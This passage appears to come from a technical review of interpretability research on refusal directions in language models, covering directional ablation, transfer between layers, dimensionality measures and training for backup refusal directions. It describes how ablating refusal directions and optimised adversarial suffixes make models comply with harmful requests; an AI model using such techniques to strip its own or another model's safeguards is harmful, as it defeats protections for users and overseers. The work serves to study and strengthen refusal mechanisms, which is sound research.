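Labunets tested whether this variety affects the model's activations by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Labunets used the same questions for every copy, but the number of different first tokens across a copy's refusals was 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16. The copies were compared at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. When the first tokens were more varied, the activations had a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction reduced refusals less.

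This experiment is the best evidence so far that training data affects how concentrated refusal is within a layer, because it changes the openings while holding the questions fixed. But it is a small experiment on one small model, and the copies needed different amounts of training to reach the same refusal rate. It also doesn't show that the higher stable rank weakened the ablation.

Another comparison in the same study suggests that stable rank doesn't fully explain how many refusals ablation removes. OLMo-2's developers released checkpoints from several stages of its training. The stable ranks at the supervised fine-tuning stage largely overlap with those at later stages, as do the lengths of the refusal vectors, yet ablation removes far fewer refusals at the supervised fine-tuning stage.

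In the chemistry experiment, Labunets ablated only one vector at a time. The remaining refusals could depend on a second direction, on many others, or on a single direction that the difference-in-means method estimates badly when openings vary. Ablating two, three or more directions in the same fine-tuned copies would help distinguish these possibilities.

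## Whether one layer's direction works at other layers

A refusal direction *transfers* from layer A to layer B if the direction measured at A still affects refusal when researchers use it at B. The ablation step of the 2024 experiment assumes transfer, because it removes one layer's direction at every layer.

Some layers are poor places to intervene with any vector. Near the output, few layers remain to act on an edited activation, so layer 12's direction might fail at layer 28 even though the two layers represent refusal in the same way. Comparing it with the local direction corrects for this:

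$$\text{transfer}(A \to B) = \frac{\text{effect of } \mathbf{r}^{(A)} \text{ used at } B}{\text{effect of } \mathbf{r}^{(B)} \text{ used at } B}$$

A value of 1 means that the imported direction works as well as the local one.

Transfer is easy to confuse with similarity and persistence. Similarity is the cosine between two per-layer directions, which researchers can compute without intervening on the model. Persistence means that a vector added at one layer remains in the residual stream several layers later. An added vector can persist to a layer where nothing responds to it, and two dissimilar vectors can have the same effect on the reply.

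### What similarity predicts

If the directions of layers A and B have a cosine of $c$, ablating A's direction at B leaves this fraction of the length of B's difference vector:

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{r}^{(B)} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(A)}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(A)} \cdot \mathbf{r}^{(B)})\|}{\|\mathbf{r}^{(B)}\|} = \sqrt{1-c^2}$$

If layer A's direction and layer B's difference vector have a cosine of 0.9, ablating A's direction leaves 0.44 of the length of B's vector. For example, suppose A's direction lies along the first axis and B's difference vector is (9, 4.4), with a length of about 10. Ablation leaves (0, 4.4). Ablating A's direction again changes nothing, because what remains is perpendicular to it.

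How much this remainder matters depends on which direction later components read. A component keeps none of the signal if it reads along the first axis, all of it if it reads along the second, and $1-c^2$ of it, or 19%, if it reads along B's own direction.

Addition is less sensitive to the mismatch between the two directions. Adding a vector along A's direction moves the activation along B's direction by $c$ times the vector's length, so a longer vector can make up the shortfall.

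| Cosine between A and B | Length left after ablation | Signal left along B's direction after ablation | Share of an added vector that lies along B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 50% |

So a direction could transfer well for addition and badly for ablation between the same two layers.

The estimate doesn't fit every result. In the forum study of seven small models, ablating layer 9's direction in Llama-3.1-8B gave more than twice as much compliance as ablating layer 10's. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.9 or more, ablating either one would remove at least 81% of the other layer's signal, and the compliance scores should be closer. Either the directions are unusually far apart for neighbouring layers, or refusal depends heavily on the small part in which they differ.

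### Why this is only a first estimate

Ablating A's direction at every layer up to B can leave a different residual stream at B than ablating it only at B. Each component computes its output from the stream it receives, so ablation at early layers changes what later layers write. If the outputs stayed the same, both methods would give the same result, because removing the direction from each contribution and then adding the contributions is equivalent to removing it from their sum.

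Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one made the activations on harmful prompts align less with the other in later layers, although the estimate predicts no change.

It can also predict too large an effect. Later components sometimes compensate for an earlier one that researchers have removed, which is called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several cases, including backup attention heads that become active when researchers switch off the heads that normally supply a name in a sentence, and argues that the compensation reflects opposition already present in the unmodified model. If a later component normally cancels part of a signal, removing the signal also reduces the cancelling, so the final output changes less than expected. Whether later components partly cancel the refusal signal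 in this way is unknown, but if they do, the 44% could be too low.

### Moving a vector to another layer

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports the most direct published test of transfer. The team took vectors for several behaviours, including refusal, from layer 13 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B Chat and added them at other layers. They measured the effect on multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

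The paper concludes that the vector is a general representation of the behaviour, not specific to one layer. The success at earlier layers is weak evidence for this, because a vector added at layer 8 can persist until layer 13 and act there. The vector also had the same length wherever the team added it, while activations generally get longer with depth, so it was larger relative to the activations at earlier layers.

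The drop near layer 17 isn't clear evidence against transfer either. The paper suggests that the model has already used the relevant information by then. Adding each layer's own vector at that layer also had the largest effect around layer 13, so part of the drop probably comes from where the vector was added rather than from a mismatch between the vector and the layer. The transfer ratio would separate these two causes, but the paper doesn't compute it. Similarity between layers (shown for the immediate-reward vectors) declines more slowly in the second half of the network, which also makes a sudden change of direction near layer 17 an unlikely explanation.

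According to an informal report, refusal directions also work in nearby layers. A forum commenter who experimented with the 2024 code found that different post-instruction tokens gave usable directions at different layers, and that each direction worked well when ablated in the layers around its own.

Researchers could also translate a direction before using it elsewhere. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) gives a formula for this:

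$$\mathbf{z}^{(B)} = J_{A \to B}\,\mathbf{z}^{(A)}$$

Here $J_{A \to B}$ is the matrix that describes how a small change at layer A alters the activations at a later layer B. To move a direction to an earlier layer, the formula uses a pseudo-inverse, which approximates reversing the matrix. Suppose the layers in between keep the first coordinate and add half its value to the second. The vector (1, 0) at layer A then becomes (1, 0.5) at layer B. A direction that fails at layer B in its original form might work after this translation, which would mean that the two layers represent the same information in different directions.

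### How long an added vector lasts

The residual stream carries an added vector forward, but later layers can cancel part of it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected vectors and found that the resulting change along the injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. This change was measured as a length, not a proportion, so the growth of the stream can't explain the decay, and later layers must have cancelled part of the vector. In the earlier test on Sarvam-30B, the effect of an added harm signal on the predicted words faded, but the test didn't show whether the vector itself had faded too. The exponential decay makes that more plausible, although the injected vectors had nothing to do with refusal.

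Similarity to a known direction is an unreliable sign of what the model has done with an added vector. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Zhao, 2026) splits the rise in cosine similarity after an injection into a part that follows arithmetically from adding the vector and a part that the layers compute. At the injection layer, the arithmetic part was 123% of the rise, so the model's own computation must have lowered the cosine slightly. Five layers later, the computed part was 100% of the rise, but this figure is harder to interpret because whatever remains of the original vector would also raise the cosine without new computation.

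Vectors at different layers can have similar effects even when the earlier vector doesn't turn into the later one on its way through the network. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a separate vector at each layer of two models to improve their mathematical reasoning. Vectors at many layers brought similar gains, but the change that an early vector produced at a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there.

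The changes became much more alike by the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average final changes produced from different layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the change produced at the last layer. So two layers' vectors may have similar effects later in the network even if the cosine between them is low. Sinii and colleagues didn't use one layer's vector at another layer, so it is still unknown whether these vectors transfer. The vectors were also trained for their effect on the answer, so they may resemble a layer's usual activations less than difference-in-means vectors would.

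### Three ablations of Llama-3.1-8B

A 2026 forum experiment tested transfer by ablation, which is closer to the 2024 design. The author computed a direction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and 297 harmless ones, using the end-of-turn token right after the request. The author then compared three ablations on 100 harmful test prompts: removing layer 12's direction at every layer, removing each layer's own direction at that layer, and removing each layer's own direction at every layer except layer 12.

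| Directions ablated | Loss of refusal | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The percentages are too close to rank the three conditions, since they differ by one reply in 100. The author read the replies still counted as refusals under the first two ablations and found that none was a refusal. One reply about hazardous waste, for example, contained the word "cannot" in an ordinary sentence. Because every condition is at or near the maximum, the percentages wouldn't show a real difference in strength.

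The refusal scores show that layer 12's direction alone suppressed refusal openings more thoroughly than the 32 local directions did, a difference that doesn't appear in the reply counts. If the scores are log-odds like those of Arditi and colleagues, layer 12's −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% that the reply opens with a refusal token, and the local directions' −0.98 to about 27%. The model always picked its most likely next token in this experiment, so even at 27% it would usually open with something else.

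Ablating each layer's local direction does not remove the whole difference, because the local directions come from the unmodified model. Suppose the difference vector is (10, 0) at one layer and the next layer adds (2, 5), so that the next direction normally points along (12, 5). If ablation removes the first vector, only (2, 5) is left at the next layer. Removing the direction of (12, 5) from it leaves a vector of length 3.8, about 71% of the length of what that layer added. Ablating a fixed direction, by contrast, keeps that direction out of the stream at every layer.

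Another possible cause is that ablation sets a component to zero, which may not be its usual value on harmless prompts. If the component along a late layer's direction is normally +10 on harmful prompts and −10 on harmless ones, zero is halfway between them and could leave the model without a clear signal to refuse or comply. Affine editing, which sets the component to its average on harmless prompts, would test this.

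The experiment shows that layer 12's direction is useful well beyond layer 12, at least in this model and with these prompts. Its main limits are that it used only one model and scored responses by keyword. On 100 harmless prompts without any intervention, the keyword search counted 15 responses as refusals, but the author read them and found that none was a refusal of the usual kind. The search would also have missed refusals worded in unexpected ways.

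This result also conflicts with the forum study of seven models, in which ablating layer 12's direction in the same model gave only 30% compliance. Differences in token, prompts or scoring might explain the gap, but the model version can't. Until someone runs both experiments on the same prompts, it is safer to limit the claim that layer 12's direction transfers to one token and one set of prompts.

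### Redundancy or one signal carried forward

Because leaving out layer 12 made no difference, the author concludes that several layers carry refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary. This would mean that the model computes the refusal signal more than once, so refusals survive the loss of any one copy.

The result doesn't support this conclusion, because a model with only one copy of the refusal signal would produce the same result. Suppose layer 8 writes the signal, no other layer adds to it, and the residual stream carries it to the final layer. Ablation at layers 9, 10 and 11 would remove the signal before it reached layer 12, so leaving layer 12 out of the ablation would change nothing.

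Leaving one layer out of the ablation changes the intervention very little when neighbouring layers have similar directions. If layer 12 is left out, even a signal written along its direction just before that layer could affect only layer 12 before the ablation at layer 13. If the directions of layers 12 and 13 had a cosine of 0.95, that ablation would leave 31% of the signal's length and reduce its component along layer 12's direction to about 10% of the original.

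A better test would ablate layer 12's direction only at layer 12, at all token positions, and then measure the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at every later layer. If later layers only carry layer 12's signal forward, the removed part should stay missing, and refusals should fall about as much as when the direction is ablated at every layer. If later layers compute the signal again, the difference should return, and the model should still refuse many harmful prompts.

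A returning signal still wouldn't prove that a second copy existed, since later layers might rebuild the signal from the harmfulness signal. Researchers could find its source by repeating the single ablation while holding the outputs of chosen later components at the values they take under ablation everywhere. The components whose outputs must be held to stop the signal from returning are the ones that rebuild it. Leaving out a wide block of layers, such as 8 to 16, would also be more informative than leaving out one.

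Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a related test by adding vectors. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on simple language tasks, including turning verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, which left in place everything the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had already produced a separate, lasting signal from the vector, the steering effect should have survived the subtraction.

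In all 14 cases, seven per model, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the added vector was subtracted late in the network. The earliest subtraction that left much of the effect intact was at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This suggests that the effect depends on the added vector for many layers, and that the layers in between don't quickly replace it with something that persists after the vector is removed.

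The test has a weakness if added vectors decay. If only 40% of the vector remains at the later layer, subtracting all of it leaves −60%, which pushes in the opposite direction and could erase a lasting signal. A version for refusal should therefore subtract only what remains along the vector at that layer. The main steering vectors in the study were also very large, 77 times the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so the results may not apply to signals of ordinary size.

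The same study suggests why a single-layer test could fail for refusal even without a second copy. Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's activation with the one from a run where the model did the task. Replacing it at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at every remaining layer. The other tokens still held their old activations, and later attention could read from them. The single ablation should therefore cover all token positions.

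### Combining directions from several layers

Wollschläger and colleagues report that ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers together worked no better than ablating one. This suggests that the directions don't each capture a separate part of refusal. The paper gives no figures for this result and doesn't list the layers combined, so it is hard to tell how strong a test it was.

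In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more representationally independent directions, found by optimisation, suppressed more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction. If the test of directions from other layers also used this model, as the main comparison beside it did, those directions had room to improve on the first one, and the first direction's effectiveness can't fully explain why they didn't. Anything they added to the first direction probably had little to do with refusal.

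*Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct* reports that stacking the directions from layers 7 to 10 raised compliance in Llama-3.2-1B. Also adding the directions from layers 13 to 15 raised compliance by so little that the change might be noise.

The same author's later runs on 500 prompts show how the gain depends on the number of layers.

| Layers combined | Llama-3.2-1B compliance | Llama-3.2-3B compliance |
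|---|---|---|
| Best one | 25% | 26% |
| Best three | 37% | 34% |
| Best five | 30% | 37% |
| All of layers 1 to 15 | 33% | Not tested |

The two findings are compatible. Removing another layer's direction can help only if part of it lies outside the directions already removed and refusal depends on that part. This is more likely in Llama-3.2-1B, whose directions vary more between layers than those of models whose directions stay similar across a block of late layers.

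The result for all 15 layers also suggests that poor transfer isn't the main reason ablation works badly in Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating every layer's own direction should remove all of the original average difference at those layers. If the main problem were that layer 9's direction doesn't capture the difference at other layers, this should have removed most refusals. But two thirds of the possible compliance was still missing, and the coherence score for the replies fell from 0.95 to 0.82. The remaining refusals must depend on something the averages don't capture, such as features that vary from prompt to prompt, or on differences that arise only after the ablation has changed the computation.

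## What low dimension at one layer implies for the whole network

When one direction controls refusal at layer 12 of a model, it is tempting to conclude that refusal is one-dimensional in the whole model. The inference rests on three premises:

1. At some layer $l$, $k$ directions control refusal.
2. Later layers inherit those $k$ directions from layer $l$.
3. Earlier layers serve only to compute them.

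If all three hold, refusal seems to be $k$-dimensional throughout the network. This reconstruction of the argument and the small invented models used to test it are original to this report. The experiments come from the studies named.

### Control at the chosen layer

There is good evidence that a few directions can control refusal, at least for safety refusals. Arditi and colleagues needed one direction in each of 13 models, and Wang and colleagues needed one in each of two models. But both teams ablated the direction at many layers, so neither result is strictly about a single layer $l$.

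*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* comes closer, because its baseline experiment removes one direction only at the input of a single layer. In each of four models, the study tried every layer and kept the one where this ablation led to the most harmful replies.

Choosing the layer where a single direction works best is a sensible way to find a layer worth studying, but it favors layers where refusal has low dimension. Suppose refusal in a model depended on three directions at layer 10, one at layer 13 and six at layer 20. The search would pick layer 13, and a dimension count there would correctly give 1. That count would describe the layer with the fewest directions, which is the one least likely to be typical of the others.

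### One direction per layer, three across layers

There are good reasons to think that low dimension at one layer carries over to the whole network. The residual stream carries everything forward unless a later layer cancels it, and neighbouring layers often have similar refusal directions. In some models, ablating one layer's direction throughout the network also suppresses refusal.

But a layer can change the direction of a signal it inherits. In the earlier example of a turning direction, the difference vectors at three successive layers were (10, 0, 0), (12, 5, 0) and (12, 5, 13). Each layer has one direction, so a researcher who measured any single layer would find one dimension. The *cross-layer span*, the space spanned by the directions of all the layers together, has three dimensions because none of the vectors is a linear combination of the other two.

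A rank of 3 makes the vectors sound more different than they are, since the cosines between them are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.65. The *participation ratio* is a softer count. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table of cosines between the vectors, which measure how much of their total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular axes:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

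Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain how the participation ratio differs from rank. The participation ratio never exceeds the rank. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both measures equal $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to $D+1$ but barely changes the participation ratio.

For per-layer directions scaled to length 1, the formula simplifies. The eigenvalues add up to the number of layers $L$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared cosines, so

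$$\text{PR} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} \cos^2(\mathbf{r}^{(i)}, \mathbf{r}^{(j)})}$$

The effective dimension is 1 divided by the average squared cosine in the similarity heatmap, counting the diagonal. This simplified formula is an original derivation that uses only standard algebra. In the example, the nine squared cosines add up to 6.56, so the effective dimension is 9/6.56, or about 1.37.

Rank is the number of directions you would have to remove to erase all three vectors. The participation ratio reflects how evenly the vectors spread over those directions. Here the eigenvalues are 2.53, 0.40 and 0.07, so the best single direction accounts for 84% of the total squared length, and the best two account for 98%.

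Even with an effective dimension of 1.37, removing one direction may not stop the model from refusing. Removing the best single direction leaves the third layer's vector with 53% of its length, because that vector lies furthest from the other two, and the model's refusals could depend on what remains there.

The gap between the counts grows with the number of layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the cosine between any two of its refusal directions is 0.9. The rank is 32, but the participation ratio is 1.2. With cosines of 0.5, the rank is still 32 and the participation ratio is 3.7.

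Rank is also nearly useless for measured directions. Each estimate contains random error, so 32 estimated directions will almost always have rank 32, even if the true direction is the same at every layer. Errors also raise the participation ratio, but by less. If the true directions are identical and errors lower the cosine between each pair of estimates from 1 to 0.8, the ratio rises from 1 to about 1.5.

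Neither number measures causal importance, because later components may use a direction with a small eigenvalue, and a direction with a large one may have no effect on the reply.

### What later layers add

Inheritance also assumes that later layers leave the refusal signal mostly unchanged. Weng and colleagues found that late MLPs write much of the refusal evidence, which counts against this assumption. Some layers also remove refusal evidence.

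The two effects can be compared by dividing the total refusal evidence that some layers remove by the total that others add. Instruction tuning cut the median ratio from 0.78 to 0.32 for MLPs and from 1.66 to 1.20 for attention, so even in tuned models attention removed more of this evidence than it added.

Instruction tuning increases the evidence that the late MLPs write for refusal words more than the evidence they write for other words. Weng and colleagues compared the evidence for refusal words with that for 16 matched sets of other words. The median ratio was 1.10 before instruction tuning and 4.20 after it, where 1 would mean equal evidence for both.

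So later layers do much more than pass the signal on, but these results don't show that those layers add dimensions. The evidence score combines many word scores into a single number, so it can't distinguish a layer that strengthens an existing direction from one that writes along a new direction favouring the same words.

### How one number can fill three dimensions

Even if each layer passed all the information to the next, the dimension could still change because MLPs are nonlinear. Many use some version of the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

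Suppose that everything about refusal at layer $l$ is a single number $s$ along one axis. The next MLP reads $s$ and writes $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(s-2)$ along two other axes. The stream then contains

$$\big(s,\ \text{ReLU}(s-1),\ \text{ReLU}(s-2)\big)$$

| $s$ | Activation after the MLP |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) |

The three activations span three dimensions, even though $s$ alone determines all three coordinates. As $s$ increases, the activation moves along a line that bends away from its original direction. With more units of this kind, varying one number could produce activations that span as many dimensions as the layer has.

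"One-dimensional" can mean that the activations depend on one independent quantity or that they span one direction. Here they still depend on one quantity, but the number of directions they span rises from 1 to 3. A purely linear layer couldn't increase that number, because multiplying by a matrix never increases the rank.

Ablating one direction is enough to remove $s$ before the MLP, but not after it. If researchers remove the first axis before the MLP, they set $s$ to 0, and all three coordinates become 0. If they remove it only after the MLP, a prompt with $s = 3$ becomes (0, 2, 1), and a later component could still recover the value of $s$ from the other two coordinates.

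The participation ratio would barely reflect this. It is 1.06 for the three activations in the table, because the first coordinate and the others rise together.

Something similar happens in a real model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line.

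The model stores that count, a single number, along several directions. The team averaged the activations after an early layer for every count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages, which formed a twisting curve in that space. When the team replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, the model broke the line in a different place, so it uses this representation.

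A linear regression predicted the character count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, close to the maximum of 1. This fit shows that one direction tracks the count, but not that the count occupies only that direction. Similarly, if a refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, that doesn't show that refusal occupies only that direction.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own dimension, which would waste space, and putting them all on a single line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. Refusal may need less of a compromise, because a model mostly needs to distinguish refusing from answering. Whether refusal follows a similar curve is unknown, and a difference-in-means couldn't reveal one because it compares only two averages.

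### What a narrow point reveals about earlier layers

The claim that earlier layers serve only to compute the $k$ directions can reasonably be defended. A model may need hundreds of features to recognise a dangerous request, but one could treat these as part of recognising harm and say that refusal begins only where they are combined. Under this definition, the earlier computation would not add dimensions to refusal, however complex it was.

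If refusal begins at layer 12, though, it can't be $k$-dimensional at layer 5, so under this defence the claim no longer covers the whole network.

Without such a definition, finding a single refusal dimension at one layer doesn't show how many sources contribute to it. For example, five detectors, for violence, fraud, weapons, privacy and self-harm, could all write along one direction at layer $l$. A value of 10 along it could come from one detector writing 10 or from all five writing 2 each. The layer has one refusal dimension in both cases, even though the detectors may occupy five separate dimensions a few layers earlier.

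*Component and Dimension Sparsity* shows how many parts of a real model contribute to such a direction. The study took the direction at each model's chosen layer and removed it from the outputs of individual attention blocks and MLPs upstream. It then dropped components from the set treated this way, one at a time, as long as the effect on refusal stayed nearly the same.

| Model | Upstream components | Components kept | Effect, compared with ablation at the chosen layer |
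|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 13 | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 11 | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 10 | 101% |

In every model, at least ten components feed a single direction. This matters more for the argument about dimension than how few components are enough, which is what the paper emphasises. The components' largest outputs fall on different coordinates of the residual stream, so they don't all write the same vector, and the direction at the chosen layer is the sum of quite different contributions.

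Some of these contributions oppose each other. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs at layers 12 and 14 reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction on harmful prompts. A measurement at the chosen layer shows only the net effect of these contributions.

The ten components may not be ten separate detectors, because several MLPs could respond to a single signal from an earlier attention block. The components that the search discarded can also supply some of the signal. Removing the direction from only those components had 35% of the full effect in Qwen3-4B, but less than 4% in Gemma and Phi.

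### Bypasses through other tokens

If all information relevant to refusal had to pass through $k$ numbers at layer $l$, those numbers would form a *bottleneck*, and anything earlier in the network could affect refusal only by changing them. Finding a few directions with a strong effect on refusal doesn't show that such a bottleneck exists, since other directions may also carry relevant information.

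In a transformer, the residual stream of one token is not a full bottleneck until the very end, because later attention blocks can read from every earlier token. Suppose the last template token has a refusal value of 10 at layer 12, and the last token of the request has a harmfulness value of 8. Setting the 10 to zero leaves the 8 in place. At layer 15, attention could copy the 8 to the template token, and later MLPs could turn it into a refusal.

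The model's complete state at one layer includes an activation vector for every token in the prompt. For a 30-token prompt in Llama-3 8B, that is 30 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 122,880 numbers in all. A direction measured at one token describes only one of those 30 vectors.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, mapped which tokens carry information that can cause a refusal. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They then copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

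Copying at the harmful word worked from the early layers on. At the next token, a question mark in this example, copying did almost nothing in the early layers but had a very strong effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens, then returned at the last token, but not to its earlier strength. Averages over 40 pairs of prompts showed a similar pattern, and the further a token was from the harmful word, the deeper the layers where copying worked.

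A study that measured only the last token would therefore miss places where the signal has a larger effect. Hu and colleagues conclude that the signal at the last token is a weakened version of an earlier one. The difference could also arise partly because an activation copied near the harmful word can influence every later token, while one copied at the last token can influence only that token and the reply.

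The experiment shows that several tokens carry information that can produce a refusal, so even if refusal is one-dimensional at one token, information at the others could still produce it. The experiment copied whole activations, so it doesn't give a dimension for any of these tokens.

The model may not use the remaining routes when one is blocked. Hu and colleagues also examined adversarial suffixes, strings of text added after a harmful request to make the model comply. A suffix can't change the activations of the tokens before it, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The early pattern often persisted while the suffix suppressed the signal at the last token, but such attacks can still succeed. In those cases, the information at earlier tokens evidently wasn't enough to restore the refusal, which suggests that the later stage is narrower in practice than the architecture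 requires.

### One direction removed everywhere

Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token blocks these routes for that direction, which makes it such an effective test but also changes what the result means.

Arditi and colleagues remove the direction twice per layer, so a 30-token prompt in the 32-layer Llama-3 8B undergoes 1,920 removals before the model generates its first token. All the removals use the same vector, but together they intervene jointly on 1,920 numbers in the model's state, one per removal.

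If refusals stop, they depended on that direction at one or more of these places. The result doesn't show that refusals depended on the direction at every one of these places, or that one direction would be enough at any particular layer. In the ReLU example, removing the first axis everywhere eliminates the signal, but removing it only after the MLP does not.

Wang and colleagues also ablate jointly across layers, and their "one dimension" can be a different direction at each of about eleven layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

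The success of ablating one direction is also weak evidence about how many features take part in refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept the evidence that several features do, but they found that ablating one direction at every layer and token sharply increased harmful replies in all four models they tested. They conclude that the extra features provide no working backup. If refusal requires every feature to work, disabling one is enough to stop it, however many there are.

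Coalson and Hong then trained models to have a backup for the refusal direction. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it throughout the network, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then looks for another refusal direction in the retrained model, removes both directions, and trains again, repeating this process. On average, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against the trained models 1.6% of the time.

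The test for whether a new direction is geometrically distinct from the earlier ones is very weak. A unit vector passes if its component outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so two directions could be almost parallel and still count as independent. The training provides better evidence, because if a model refuses when all the earlier directions are missing from every layer, its refusal must depend on something outside them.

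The number of directions that control refusal depends on training, and further training can increase it without changing the architecture. A one-direction result for an ordinary chat model therefore reflects how its developers trained it.

### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. In the ReLU example, the three axes are perpendicular, but all three coordinates depend on $s$. A count of perpendicular refusal directions may therefore include the same signal several times.

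Wollschläger and colleagues define their stricter test, *representational independence*, by comparing cosines with and without ablation. Two directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ pass it if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{u}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{v}}, \mathbf{u}) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{v}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{u}}, \mathbf{v})$$

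Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{v}}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mathbf{v}$ is removed from the stream at that layer and all earlier ones, so it also reflects what the earlier layers compute from the altered stream.

Two refusal directions can be perpendicular and still affect each other. In the earlier experiment on 128 harmful prompts, ablating either the difference-in-means direction or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers. Geometry can't explain this, because removing $\mathbf{v}$ from an activation leaves its component along a perpendicular $\mathbf{u}$ unchanged and shortens the activation, which by itself would slightly raise its cosine with $\mathbf{u}$. The drop must come from later components that normally use one direction when they write along the other.

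However, independent directions do exist. To find them, Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty to their optimisation method for any change in the other direction's cosine over the first 90% of the layers. They searched repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and all those already found. Because results varied greatly between runs, they trained five candidates each time and kept the best.

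The search found several such directions, and ablating any one of them affected refusal far more than ablating a random vector. The effect was weaker for directions found later in the search. That could mean a model has only a few independent directions, or that each new constraint makes the optimisation harder.

When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each direction they added. With four directions, it exceeded the effect of ablating the difference-in-means direction, and directions after the fourth added less. They interpret these gains as evidence that the directions reflect several independent mechanisms rather than the same one.

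The experiment is good evidence that refusal depends on more than a single direction. It is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because the definition is based on how strongly the activations express a direction, not how the model uses it. A hypothetical model with a single decision rule can produce the same results.

Suppose a model adds up six coordinates and refuses if the total is above 8. The first coordinate, along the difference-in-means direction, averages 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The other five each average 1.2 on both, so they don't separate the two groups. The total then averages 10 on harmful prompts and 6 on harmless ones.

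| Coordinates set to zero | Average total on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The difference-in-means coordinate | 6 |
| One of the other five | 8.8 |
| Three of the other five | 6.4 |
| Four of the other five | 5.2 |

If individual prompts vary around these averages, removing one of the five coordinates will stop a few refusals, and removing more will stop more. Removing four will have a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means coordinate. The numbers are chosen to match the result in Gemma. All six directions are representationally independent in practice, as long as no later component rewrites these coordinates and they make up little of the activation's total length, even though whether the model refuses depends on only one axis, the sum.

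Harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along any direction perpendicular to their difference-in-means at a given layer and token. If ablating such a direction reduces refusals, the effect must come from something both groups share, from variation between individual prompts, or from other layers and tokens. The direction may support refusal without carrying any information about harm.

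Wollschläger and colleagues also checked whether ordinary text can reach these directions. They optimised suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions and to make the model comply. The suffixes greatly reduced that direction's expression, and the attacks succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. So text can change how strongly the direction is expressed. We can conclude less from the similar success rates, because the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly.

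### What does follow

Finding that refusal is low-dimensional at one layer supports several narrower claims. If removing one direction at every token in layer $l$ alone stops refusals, those refusals depend on that direction at that layer, on the prompts tested. If refusals stop only when researchers remove the direction at many layers, they depend on it somewhere among those layers.

If the $k$ directions, taken at all tokens, are a full bottleneck, later layers can't recover any information about refusal that isn't in those coordinates. They can spread that information over more dimensions, as in the ReLU example, but they can't add to it. If the later layers were also linear, the refusal signal at any later layer would span at most $k$ dimensions per token position in the prompt.

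None of these claims limits the number of upstream sources or implies that different layers use the same directions. The claim that refusal is $k$-dimensional throughout the network also fails at layer 0 in any model. The template tokens have identical activations there on every prompt, so refusal has no dimensions at those tokens, and everything that distinguishes a harmful request is still in the request's own tokens.

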